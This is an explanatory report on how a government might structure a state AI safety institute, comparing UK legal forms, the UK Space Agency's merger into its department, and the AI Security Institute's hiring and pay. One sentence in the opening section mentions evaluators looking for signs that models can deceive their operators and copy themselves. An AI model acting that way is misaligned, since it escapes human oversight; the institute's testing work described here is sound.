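# Civil service unit or independent public body: how to set up a state AI safety institute

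## The institutes and the legal forms a government can choose from

A state AI safety institute is a publicly funded organisation that tests advanced AI systems, researches their risks and reports its findings to government. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. Each of these governments has had to decide where in the state to put its institute, which affects who employs the staff and how closely a minister can direct their work.

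The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a good example of what these institutes do. Its founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on safety, and setting up voluntary channels for companies, researchers and governments to share information. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers may measure how much a model helps someone preparing a cyber attack or a chemical weapon, try to break its safeguards as a determined user would, or look for signs that it can deceive its operators and copy itself. In one recent comparison of hacking ability, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed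 about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. By October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AISI was also working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little human supervision.

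AISI is not a regulator. DSIT stated at the outset that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. DSIT argued that the state should do the testing because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where nobody else could verify the results, and because evaluations that touch on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold. Both are reasons for a public tester free of commercial pressure, but neither establishes how independent of ministers it needs to be.

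The government created the AI Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and announced in November that it would become an institute (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*). The institute kept the taskforce's safety research and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, while DSIT's policy staff took over the work on public-sector uses of AI. It became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 because the then technology secretary wanted a name that reflected a focus on security risks (Kyle, 2025). By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. AISI was a directorate of DSIT, an ordinary unit inside the department, until July 2026, when the government broke DSIT up and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The Cabinet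 Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced no change in AISI's legal form.

### What it means to be a civil servant

A British civil servant is an employee of the Crown, the legal entity in whose name central government acts. The Cabinet Office's *Classification Of Public Bodies*, guidance for departments that dates from 2016 and is still in use, gives the fullest official account of who counts as a civil servant and which bodies employ them. Civil servants have roles, grades and salaries that are broadly comparable across government, and they can apply for posts in most other parts of it. They must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires political impartiality, among other things. A machine-learning researcher who takes a permanent job in a directorate therefore joins the whole service, with its pay structure and rules, even if she only ever works in the test lab.

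People who work for public bodies outside the Crown are usually public servants rather than civil servants. They are still public sector employees, but they have a contract with one particular body, their grades and pay vary more between bodies, and they usually follow that body's own code of conduct. Departments can also take on contractors, or secondees on loan from other employers, without making them civil servants. The Cabinet Office regards contractors as a short-term measure and tells departments with a long-term need to consider another model.

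A body with its own legal personality can sign contracts, own property and employ people in its own name, while a body without one does these things as part of its department.

The Cabinet Office sorts arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers, into three categories: executive agencies, non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments. The guiding principle is how much freedom from ministerial control a body needs to do its job. Foster (2016), in *Tidying of the quangos*, reported that a review for the Cabinet Office had judged the previous classification "not fit for purpose" and had found that even departmental officials were unsure about the three main types.

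### Units that belong to a department

A directorate is part of a department, not an arm's-length body. The Cabinet Office guidance has no entry for directorates, and the closest match is what it calls an office or taskforce, a distinct team within a department. A minister can create one at will, without legislation. Civil servants staff it, with outside support if required, and a minister or departmental official appoints the head, who is usually also a civil servant. It has no legal personality or accounts of its own, and it follows the department's rules and processes.

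Some of these offices have a non-executive chair or members, whom ministers usually appoint to give strategic direction. AISI similarly has a chair and, since the autumn of 2026, a vice-chair, a post announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Under the guidance, an office or taskforce is normally expected to last less than three years, but AISI passed its third anniversary in November 2026. A form designed for temporary projects is now used permanently for a research laboratory, arguably because it was the quickest to set up.

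An executive agency looks more like a separate organisation. It has a chief executive, published targets and its own annual accounts, and the public may know its name better than its ministry's. The Met Office, which forecasts the weather, and the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency are both executive agencies. However, according to the government's current guidance page, *Public bodies*, an executive agency is administratively distinct from its department but legally remains part of it. It has no separate legal personality, its money comes from the department's budget, and its staff are civil servants.

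An executive agency is therefore part of the civil service. If the government made AISI into one, its permanent staff would still work for the Crown on civil service terms. The UK Space Agency, which people often name as the independent alternative to a directorate, was an executive agency until it lost even that status on 1 April 2026.

The home department creates an executive agency, sometimes under legislation but often without it. The minister appoints the chief executive, through a process that the Civil Service Commissioners oversee, and a non-executive chair. The Cabinet Office intends the form for units that carry out a department's executive functions rather than give policy advice. That distinction is hard to apply to the AI Security Institute, because testing models is clearly an executive function but the institute also lists informing policymakers about new capabilities and risks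 among its main tasks. If the government converted the institute into an executive agency, it would have to decide whether the staff who inform policymakers move with the testers or stay in the department.

### A department without a minister

A non-ministerial department is a government department without its own minister. Examples include the Food Standards Agency, the tax authority HM Revenue & Customs and the energy regulator Ofgem. The Cabinet Office says the form is for matters where direct political oversight is "unnecessary or inappropriate". The prime minister usually establishes the department, which usually has its own legal personality and receives its budget directly from Parliament. A senior civil servant normally runs it as chief executive, alongside an independent chair. A sponsoring minister in another department usually appoints the board, often after a parliamentary committee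 has examined the candidates, and usually answers for the department in Parliament.

Non-ministerial departments are perhaps the clearest evidence that employment and independence are separate questions. All their staff are civil servants, yet the Cabinet Office ranks them as the freest of the three types of arm's-length body, with more control over both policy and operations than the other two.

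Governments seldom set up a new body as a non-ministerial department. Some of these departments report directly to Parliament with no minister to speak for them, and Treasury guidance has raised the concern that this weakens accountability. An AI institute in this form would have a good deal of protection from political direction. But no cabinet minister's own department would depend on its work, which may make the government less likely to act on its warnings.

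### Bodies outside the department

A non-departmental public body has a role in national government but is not part of any department. Arts Council England and the Environment Agency are examples. In its standard form, it has its own legal personality, outside the Crown, and employs its own staff, who are public servants but not civil servants. Ministers appoint the chair and the other non-executive board members. The body normally chooses its own chief executive, in consultation with ministers. A sponsor department usually sets the strategic framework and pays a grant in aid, a regular sum that the body can spend as it chooses within broad limits.

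Departments can establish these bodies by Act of Parliament, by royal charter or by incorporating a company. An Act is the most durable route because it gives the body a statutory footing, meaning duties or powers that ministers cannot remove by themselves. Under the guidance, a department should expect to need the body for at least three years.

There is also an advisory variety, a committee of outside experts with a small secretariat and no legal personality. It would not suit an institute that runs experiments. The Cabinet Office suggests that the ordinary form may be better where a committee needs staff to carry out work such as investigations, and cites as an example the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety in British workplaces.

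HSE is an unusual example because all its staff, including the chief executive, are civil servants, although the Cabinet Office classifies it as a non-departmental public body. Both facts are set out in the framework document it agreed with its sponsor, the Department for Work and Pensions (Health and Safety Executive, 2025). The combination is possible because HSE is a *Crown* non-departmental public body, as the Health and Safety Executive's *Board Operating Framework* describes it. HSE has a separate statutory existence under section 10 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 but remains part of the Crown.

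HSE still has real independence from ministers. Its board appoints the chief executive, although the Secretary of State must consent and sets the terms. The Secretary of State can direct HSE in the interests of safety, but not to intervene in a particular enforcement case or to give HSE new functions. A similar rule for an AI institute would let a minister set its priorities for the year but not intervene in individual model evaluations. Civil service status does limit HSE, which cannot change its staff's terms and conditions on its own and deals directly with the press only under an exemption from the Civil Service Code agreed with its department.

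Giving AISI the same form would go against Cabinet Office guidance, which says that departments should not set up new Crown bodies of this kind. The Cabinet Office counts only three and treats them as exceptions. Parliament is not bound by the guidance and could legislate for a fourth, but a department that proposed one would have to argue against the government's own policy.

### Companies, charities and universities

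A government-owned company can also be an arm's-length body. "Company" describes how an organisation is incorporated, under the Companies Act 2006, while "arm's-length body" describes its relation to government. The Cabinet Office calls it a misconception to treat the two as alternatives, as people sometimes do.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards, is the closest thing Britain has to a scientific testing institute in company form. According to the framework document that NPL (2025) agreed with DSIT, the Secretary of State owned the whole company. The Secretary of State appoints the chair, and the board selects the chief executive with the shareholder's approval. A senior official from the department sits on the board as a director. The shareholder must approve the corporate plan each year but stays out of daily operations. The company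 employs its own staff, who are not civil servants, so the annual civil service pay guidance does not apply to them. The board decides how many people to hire and on what terms, taking wider public sector pay policy into account, but the Treasury must approve the chief executive's pay above a certain level.

NPL has a good deal of freedom for a body that the state owns outright, but AISI would probably not gain as much by becoming a company, because part of NPL's freedom comes from how it earns its income. The Treasury and the Office for National Statistics class NPL as a public corporation, meaning a body that covers more than half its costs by selling goods or services at market prices. NPL charges commercial rates and aims to pay the government a dividend. AISI is publicly funded and sells nothing comparable. If the government made it a company without changing how it is funded, it would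 most likely be classed as a non-departmental public body, even though it had shares or members, and would be subject to the controls that apply to such bodies.

Charity status likewise adds to a body's classification rather than replacing it, and the Cabinet Office notes that some public bodies are also registered charities. A charity must exist only for charitable purposes, and it is subject to the High Court's jurisdiction over charity law. An incorporated charity employs its own staff, and its trustees normally appoint the head. Trustees owe their duty to the charity's purposes, so a minister has less influence over them than over the board of an ordinary public body. To set up the charity, the founders would incorporate it and register it with the charity regulator.

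An institute hosted by a university falls outside the Cabinet Office's categories. The government would sign a grant agreement or contract with an existing university rather than create a new body. The university would employ the researchers on its own terms and appoint the director, with the department's agreement if the contract required it. The institute would have no legal personality of its own. This is the easiest way to exempt scientists from civil service rules. It fits badly with one of DSIT's original reasons for having a state institute, that national security tests require secret knowledge, because the university would have to provide security-cleared staff and premises fit to hold classified material.

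### Two choices in one grid

The table compares employment status with distance from ministers. Its first four rows follow the degrees of freedom that the Cabinet Office guidance assigns to each category. In practice, an individual body may be closer to or further from its minister than its row suggests.

| Distance from ministers | Staff are civil servants | Staff are not civil servants |
|---|---|---|
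| Inside a department, under a minister's direct control | Directorate (AISI) | No standard form, though secondees and contractors can work in a directorate |
| Legally inside a department, with its own chief executive | Executive agency (Met Office) | No standard form |
| Outside the department, with its own board and a minister who sets or approves the strategy | Crown non-departmental public body (Health and Safety Executive) | Ordinary non-departmental public body (Arts Council England); government-owned company (National Physical Laboratory) |
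| No minister in charge | Non-ministerial department (Food Standards Agency) | Parliamentary body (National Audit Office) |
| Outside government, tied to it by the terms of its funding | None | University host; independent charity |

Civil servants staff the bodies in each of the first four rows. A government could, at least in principle, make its AI testers independent of ministers and still keep them in the civil service. It could also avoid civil service pay and recruitment rules without giving up much influence. The minister who owns NPL, for example, appoints its chair and approves its plans. The entry opposite the non-ministerial department is a class of bodies that Parliament sets up for itself. One of these, the National Audit Office, examines government spending, answers directly to Parliament and employs public servants.

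The two choices partly constrain each other. There is no standard form for a unit inside a department whose permanent staff are not civil servants, so a government that wants to employ staff outside the civil service must also accept some distance from the department. A government that wants a more distant body staffed by civil servants faces a looser constraint, which comes more from policy than from law, because the Cabinet Office is reluctant to see new Crown bodies or non-ministerial departments.

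A body's row in the table also doesn't settle how independent it is. The Cabinet Office's *The Approvals Process for the Creation of New Arm’s Length Bodies* says that the need for a body to be demonstrably independent "does not determine the ALB's form or structure", and that independence comes from specifying how the body is to operate. How well that specification protects the body depends heavily on where it is written down. The framework documents of both HSE and NPL state that they convey no legal powers or responsibilities, and that the two sides merely agree to work within them. The bar on ministers intervening in an HSE enforcement case, by contrast, has legal force, because it limits a power that an Act of Parliament confers. Two institutes could therefore have the same legal form and the same sort of board, and one could still be far easier for a minister to pressure.

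### Getting a new body approved

The forms further down the table take longer to set up and need other people's consent. A directorate needs a minister's decision. The Cabinet Office's starting position is that departments should create a new arm's-length body only as a last resort, where there is a pressing need and no workable alternative. Before creating one, a department must ask whether the state should provide the function at all, whether an existing body already does something similar, and whether the work belongs inside a ministry. Under the guidance, the reason to place work outside a ministry is that it needs outside technical expertise and political impartiality. An institute that tests AI models can plausibly claim to need both.

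The department then submits a fully costed business case to the Cabinet Office and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Ministers in those departments decide whether to approve it, and the guidance warns applicants not to assume that they will. If ministers approve, officials agree the body's classification with the same two departments and set up the organisation. The Cabinet Office's *Setting Up a New Arm’s-Length Body (ALB)* schedules the first review for about 18 to 24 months after the body starts operating. A statutory body also needs an Act, and therefore a place in the government's legislative programme.

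Since the changes of July 2026, the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI, and it would also judge any proposal to move AISI out of the department. When it announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, it also set out plans for a OneGov Delivery Agency to manage services such as civil service recruitment, pensions and security vetting "at arm's length", but it made no such arrangement for AISI.

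## How the UK Space Agency worked and why it lost its status

The UK Space Agency was an executive agency for fifteen years, from 1 April 2011 to 31 March 2026. Its predecessor, the British National Space Centre, was a loose partnership of departments and research councils. *'We've known it's been coming for a while'* (Pultarova, 2025) reports that the centre had no independent budget, which made negotiations cumbersome with the European Space Agency (ESA), the intergovernmental organisation through which Britain pays for most of its civil space work. In March 2010 ministers announced an agency to bring the country's space activities under one management, and it began full operation after a year in shadow form.

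The agency funded companies and universities, managed British space programmes and represented the country in international ones. The UK Space Agency (2025) reported making £580.8 million available to the space sector in 2024-25. The UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee* (2026) gives the agency's allocation as nearly £3.5 billion over the five years from April 2025, including £2.8 billion for the last four. That leaves between £600 million and £700 million for 2025-26, its final year as an agency. According to Pultarova, more than 80% of its budget went to ESA.

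The agency's record was mixed. In 2024-25 it met 34 of the 39 milestones it had set itself and finished the year within 0.3% of its spending forecast. In a blog post, the UK Space Agency (2025) also credited itself with £2.2 billion of investment and revenue in the sector, though that figure depends on a judgement about how much companies would have raised without its help. In its plan for 2022 to 2025, the agency had promised a first small satellite launch from Britain in 2022, but in July 2025 it was still describing the country as drawing closer to its first vertical launch. Pultarova reports that the National Audit Office found in 2024 that the agency monitored its projects inadequately and had not secured a full return on its payments to ESA. The government cites an evaluation that found a direct economic return of £7.49 for every pound invested in ESA.

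### What the framework document settled

A framework document is a written agreement between a department and one of its arm's-length bodies on who decides what. The Treasury approves it, and the two sides place copies in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament. The UK Space Agency (2022) agreed its framework document with the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), whose responsibility for space later passed to DSIT. It covers the minister's powers, the chief executive's duties, money, staff, audit and the agency's closure. Like the HSE and NPL framework documents, it conveys no legal powers. Unlike HSE, the agency was based on a ministerial statement rather than an Act of Parliament.

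The permanent secretary, the department's most senior official, appointed the chief executive after an open competition, and the Secretary of State had to approve the choice. A director general in the department line-managed the chief executive and carried out the annual appraisal. In these respects the chief executive was much like any other senior official in the department.

The chief executive was also the agency's accounting officer, the person who answers personally for how a public body spends its money. The chief executive signed the accounts and could be summoned before the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs who examine government spending, normally alongside the permanent secretary. An accounting officer must refuse a proposal that would be improper, unworkable or poor value. If the agency's board wanted to go ahead anyway, the chief executive had to explain the refusal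 in writing to the chair and the permanent secretary. A minister who sided with the board could then direct the chief executive to proceed, but the objection would be on record.

The board had less power than its name suggests. One paragraph of the framework document says its role was "to run the Agency", but later paragraphs describe it as advisory, with no executive function. Ministers appointed its chair and other non-executive members, and a representative of the department held one seat.

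The Secretary of State approved the agency's objectives, strategy, annual business plan and budget. Ministers did not normally take part in daily management, though they could instruct the chief executive in exceptional circumstances. The agency recruited its own staff but paid them on the department's pay structure, which it could not change. The department could see any of the agency's records and question any of its people, for any purpose.

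### Two space teams in one department

The department had its own space team, the Space Directorate, which worked on policy and supervised the agency. The agency had originally done much of the policy work itself. According to Pultarova, a government review commissioned in 2021 recommended moving the national space strategy into the department and leaving the agency to carry it out. In July 2021 the agency also handed the licensing of satellite operators to the Civil Aviation Authority. By 2022 its policy role covered only individual programmes, within a framework the department set.

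Under the UK Space Agency's framework document, a minister who wanted advice on space asked the Space Directorate, which collected the agency's contribution and sent the advice to the minister. If the two teams disagreed significantly, the directorate had to include the agency's view. Before offering advice that nobody had requested, the agency had to share and discuss it with the directorate. The agency's chief executive could advise the minister directly only in exceptional circumstances, and had to copy in the department's space director.

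The directorate was also the minister's main source of advice on how well the agency was doing. The team that supervised the agency was therefore also, most of the time, its route to the minister. This division probably caused some of the duplication that ministers later complained about, since two groups of civil servants now needed to understand the same programmes.

### Who decided on a subscription to the European Space Agency

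ESA's member governments meet every few years to decide its funding. At the November 2025 meeting, Britain committed £1.7 billion to ESA programmes, according to the UK government's *Space firms to scale-up and thrive in Britain with government backing* (2026). This included a record £162 million for launch programmes. Under the 2022 framework document, several people or bodies would have a role in a commitment like this.

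The agency's specialists could work out on their own which programmes suited British companies and scientists, and what each was likely to cost. Their recommendation would then go to the minister through the Space Directorate. The agency could not commit the money itself, because it needed the department's written approval before any spending that could have "significant future cost implications", and a subscription lasting several years has such implications.

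According to DSIT's accounting officer system statement (DSIT, 2026), the department in turn needs Treasury approval for any proposal above its own spending limits. The Treasury sets those limits, and the permanent secretary delegates authority within them to directors general. They then write to the accounting officer of each arm's-length body, stating how much that body can approve. For ESA, ministers also make the final commitment, since funding is decided at a council of ministers.

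Once ministers had made the commitment and approved the year's budget, the agency could spend what the budget provided for without asking again, as long as it kept within its delegated limits. It could represent Britain in the programmes, follow their progress and manage the related work at home. But it needed the department's approval to expand or shrink a programme significantly. Ministers decided how much to spend and on what, so the agency's freedom was mostly over how to carry out a programme.

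This freedom still had some practical value. DSIT automatically treated a project run by an arm's-length body as a major project, subject to the department's highest tier of oversight, if it had a whole-life cost of at least £500 million. The threshold for projects the department managed itself was £100 million. A £200 million satellite project would therefore not automatically have been a major project while the agency ran it, but would become one after the agency joined the department.

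### The merger

On 20 August 2025 the government announced that the agency would become a unit of DSIT by April 2026. The department said the merger would bring together the people who shape space policy and those who deliver it, cut duplication and ensure "clear ministerial oversight" (Markson, 2025, *UK Space Agency to become unit within DSIT*). The agency's chief executive, Paul Bate, supported the change and said a single unit would be faster. The decision came out of a review of every arm's-length body, which the Cabinet Office had begun in April 2025 after the decision to abolish NHS England, the body that ran the health service.

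BBC News' *UK independent space agency scrapped to cut costs* reported the government's claim that the merger would also save money, but neither that report nor Markson's gives a figure. The government's later reply to the House of Lords committee, which had asked for a detailed plan, described benefits to coordination but did not quantify them. Most of the agency's money went to ESA and other programmes the government intended to keep, so any saving would have to come mainly from administration. Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, warned against damaging productive sectors "to save tiny amounts of money".

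Former employees gave Pultarova another explanation. One of them, speaking anonymously, said that from about 2020 officials in the parent department saw the agency as isolated, as a "cheerleader" for space in general, and as too ready to follow ESA's plans instead of asking what the rest of government needed. If that account is right, the government's main complaint was that it had lost control of the agency's priorities, which a merger addresses better than it addresses cost. The account comes from only a few insiders, but it is consistent with the transfer of strategy to the department after the 2021 review.

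European Spaceflight's *UK Space Agency to Lose Limited Autonomy to Government Streamlining* points out that ministers had used much the same language in 2010 to justify creating the agency. Paul Drayson, then science minister, promised a single management that would "enhance efficiencies and improve strategic decision making". Efficiency was thus an argument for gathering scattered responsibilities in an agency in 2010 and for gathering them in the department in 2025, which suggests that it is little help in deciding which legal form is better.

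The agency closed a little over seven months after the announcement. It had no founding Act for Parliament to repeal, and its framework document already provided that its assets would return to the department if it had no successor. Baroness Lloyd, the minister responsible for space, wrote to the House of Commons science committee on 11 May 2026 that the merger had taken effect on 1 April. According to the summary of the letter in *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Economy* (Beyond the Vote, 2026), ministers made the decision after the Cabinet Office's review, the new directorate would handle strategy, policy and delivery together, and the two organisations' technical systems would be fully joined by 1 June. Baroness Lloyd wrote that the merger would "put public accountability at the heart of decision-making".

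The new unit kept the name UK Space Agency. Bate stepped down, and Rebecca Evernden, a civil servant and former policy director at the agency, took over as director. According to *DSIT seeks job-share partner for UK Space Agency boss* (Markson, 2026), the department was soon advertising for a second person to share the post. In the core department, directors report to directors general, who report to the permanent secretary. The head of the UK Space Agency is now one manager in that line and no longer has the separate duty to account for an agency's money.

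### The objections and the government's reply

Scientists worried most about continuity. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Savings from scrapping UK Space Agency 'must stay in science'* quotes the society's president, Mike Lockwood, as explaining that engineers can seldom repair a spacecraft after launch. Missions therefore take many years to plan, and a country that keeps reorganising may miss its chance to join them. Simeon Barber, a space scientist at the Open University, feared a return to slower ways of working, telling BBC News that "It feels like we're going to get stuck in the mud again." He said the change would cause disruption at first and that Britain would later lose ground to its competitors.

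The second worry was Britain's standing abroad. The Royal Astronomical Society noted that the government had created the agency partly to give ESA, NASA and other space agencies one organisation to deal with. France and Germany, the largest contributors to ESA, both have dedicated agencies. Several of Pultarova's sources thought the main argument against the merger was that it would weaken Britain's position within ESA, particularly as the government had announced it three months before the funding meeting.

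Industry was more favourable, with conditions. *UK Space, Supplementary Written Evidence (SPA00106)*, which the trade association UKspace sent to Parliament in September 2025, called the merger a first step towards ending the fragmentation of space policy. UKspace asked the government to keep agency features that ministries usually lack, such as deep technical knowledge with career paths to match. It also warned that good staff might leave, and preferred missing the April deadline to rushing the merger. The Lords committee made a similar point about expertise, and thought the merger could reduce fragmentation only if the government implemented it properly.

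The UK government replied in January 2026 that specialist knowledge would "remain a core capability" of the new unit, that technical experts would have more say in policy than before, and that companies would have a simpler route into government. This answers the concern about fragmentation better than the concern about staff, because the government did not say how it would persuade specialists to stay.

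Events since then settle only part of the argument. Britain still committed £1.7 billion to ESA after the merger was announced, although the agency had its old status at the time. One of Pultarova's sources had expected work to slow down for about a year. The government had planned to publish its new approach to space in spring 2026, but the UK Space Agency's *UK Space Strategy* (2026) did not appear until 8 September. By then ministers had also broken up DSIT, so the merger may not have caused the delay.

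That second reorganisation moved the unit again, less than four months after it had joined DSIT. The UK Space Agency's contact page now lists it under the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is also named on the new strategy, alongside the Ministry of Defence.

### What carries over to an AI institute

Much of this follows from the legal form, so it would also apply to AISI if the government made it an executive agency. AISI's head would probably become an accounting officer. The minister would still approve the institute's plans and budget, and a later minister could close the agency without asking Parliament. DSIT's own agencies show that this last risk is real. Building Digital UK, which works on broadband and mobile coverage, also went from executive agency to directorate in November 2025, according to DSIT's annual report. The two agencies that DSIT kept, the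 Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office, earn most or all of their income. Four cases are too few to prove a rule, but AISI, which is publicly funded, looks more like the two that lost their agency status.

An AISI with agency status could also face the split between policy and delivery. The Cabinet Office took on AI strategy when it took over AISI, and the prime minister created a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government to drive that strategy. The agency would work beside policy teams with an interest in the same subject, and ministers could eventually make the same complaint about duplication. A framework document could reduce the risk by stating which team advises ministers on the dangers of new models and whether the institute can advise them directly.

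The UK Space Agency and AISI do very different work. The agency mostly funded and managed programmes that companies, universities and ESA carried out, and its largest decisions were about spending. AISI has its own researchers and laboratory, and its £66 million a year is about a ninth of what the agency distributed in 2024-25. Limits on large financial commitments would therefore matter less to AISI, and the rules on advice would matter more, because AISI mainly produces information. The agency's framework document has no clause protecting research findings from ministers. A body that managed programmes could do without one, but the omission would be serious for an institute whose tests might embarrass a company that ministers want to attract.

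Lockwood's argument about continuity is weaker for AI than for space, because AI testers can repeat an evaluation and change their methods within months, while a spacecraft has to work first time. The warning about losing specialists applies to both fields.

The government has not applied the case for ministerial oversight to every scientific body. In the document defending its decision to bring the Space Agency closer to ministers, it also declined to steer the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) towards space projects. It wrote that ARIA, a non-departmental public body that funds high-risk research, sets its own research agenda and that its autonomy is "fundamental to ARIA's mission and success". AISI has something in common with both bodies. Its researchers need freedom to follow the evidence, as ARIA's do, but ministers also rely on its results for decisions about national security.

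## Recruitment and pay

AISI recruits from the same small group of people as the companies whose models it tests, but pays less. Research Professional News reported in May 2024 that the House of Commons science committee had praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to let it recruit the staff it needed. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that AISI's work had depended on companies' voluntary cooperation and on access to talent, and that both needed protection.

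A civil service employer must follow rules on how it chooses staff, who can apply, what it can pay and where staff can work after they leave. The law on open competition and the nationality rules apply only to civil servants, but the main pay controls also cover most of the public bodies that could plausibly house an AI institute.

### Open competition and its exceptions

Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to select civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. In practice, a department advertises the job publicly, judges all the candidates against the same criteria and appoints the best one. It cannot offer a researcher a permanent post without this process. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, sets out the detailed rules in its Recruitment Principles and hears complaints from candidates who think a department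 has broken them.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) used this ordinary route to fill the post advertised in *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI*. It listed every selection criterion in advance, as the Commission requires, and asked candidates for a CV and a personal statement. It planned to keep a reserve list of good candidates for twelve months.

Standard recruitment methods can make it harder for AISI to find the people it wants. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a concern that name-blind applications and standardised panels, though well meant, can leave employers less able to spot niche technical talent. An AI researcher's reputation often rests on published papers and code, which are hard to assess without knowing who wrote them.

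Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify the exemption or if the appointment supports a government employment initiative. The exceptions include temporary appointments and secondments. The Civil Service Commission's *January 2026 Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026) lists a temporary director of data at the water regulator Ofwat and a secondee in a senior science post at the Ministry of Defence, both for 24 months. Exceptions at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above need the Commission's advance approval, and the Commission publishes them every month. A secondment counts as an exception even if the department held a competition for it.

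People who join by exception do not get full access to the civil service's internal job market. For instance, the Ministry of Justice closed one temporary promotion to contractors, outside secondees and anyone recruited under the first four exceptions.

### How AISI hired its technical staff

In 2024, AISI took its recruitment problem to the Civil Service Commission, which described what followed in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). DSIT argued that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed specialised AI skills that the rest of government could not supply. The candidates also had different expectations of an employer. According to the Commission, recruits in their field normally start work one week after applying.

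The Commission agreed to pilot Class Approvals. It approved a category of appointments in advance, and AISI could then hire a small number of people without open competition if the roles and the hiring process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals. Once the Commission had confidence in the process, it expanded the pilot and increased the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

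This is an organisation's favourable account of its own work. The Commission did not publish how many of AISI's staff joined by this route or how long AISI now takes to hire someone. AISI's current process for technical staff has up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders, so it probably takes well over a week.

AISI nevertheless assembled more than 100 technical staff without leaving the civil service. They make up over half of its workforce of about 200, according to the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert of 2026. The Commission was willing to relax the rule that seemed most likely to prevent this, open competition. But it described the arrangement as "earned autonomy", and could presumably withdraw that autonomy if AISI broke the conditions or the exceptions became controversial. An employer outside the civil service would not need the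 Commission's permission.

### Nationality and security vetting

Most civil service jobs are open to UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, to Europeans with settled or similar status, and to a few smaller groups. The AI Security Institute (AISI) applied these rules to a cyber security post in April 2026 and could not sponsor a visa for it. But by November, its *Careers* page stated that it could hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas. AISI may be using the Aliens' Employment Act 1955 to do this, which lets ministers permit the employment of foreign nationals when no suitable eligible candidate is available. Non-technical staff still have to meet the ordinary rules.

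Security vetting is a separate obstacle, and the requirements vary by role. Every recruit needs criminal record, identity and basic background checks. Some roles also need a Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance, which usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, for the most sensitive material, usually requires ten years. A researcher who moves from San Francisco to London can therefore start at AISI but may have to wait two years before joining a project that uses secret intelligence.

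Changing the institute's legal form would remove the nationality rules but not the vetting, because the government would still need to know who was handling its secrets, whether they worked for a ministry, a public body or a company.

### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, for researchers who try to break the safeguards on AI models, gives the technical pay scale as of September 2026.

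| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Staff receive the allowance, a supplement for technical skill, as part of their normal pay. It almost doubles a level 7 salary. AISI sets these salaries outside the government's pay framework for digital and data specialists, on the grounds that the work needs deeper expertise in AI safety.

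The employer also pays 28.97% of the base salary, excluding the allowance, into a pension. At level 7 this is about £21,600 a year, roughly half of what it would be if the allowance counted. AISI has not always made this exclusion clear to candidates. Its April advert listed a contribution of £24,624 for someone on £85,000, which is 28.97% of the whole package. The contribution on the base salary alone would have been about £12,300.

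New recruits in late 2026 received no more cash than those a year earlier, because the advertised totals had not risen. The base salary at level 4 rose by £4,860 between April and September 2026, which brings a better pension, but the allowance fell by the same amount. At level 7 the total was already £145,000 in a 2025 advert reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector. The gap in total pay is probably wider than the gap in salary, because AI companies often give their staff shares. Public employers also can't normally offer private medical insurance without the Treasury's approval.

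### Which pay controls apply outside the civil service

HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) requires the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, to approve any new appointment that pays more than £174,000 a year or carries a bonus of more than £25,000. Allowances count towards the £174,000, so AISI could not avoid the need for approval by raising its technical allowance. The threshold is not a cap, but the Treasury examines proposals more closely the further they exceed it.

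The control applies to every body that the Office for National Statistics classifies as central government, including departments, executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies. If the government turned AISI into an ordinary non-departmental public body, its staff would stop being civil servants, but the chief secretary would still have to approve its highest salaries.

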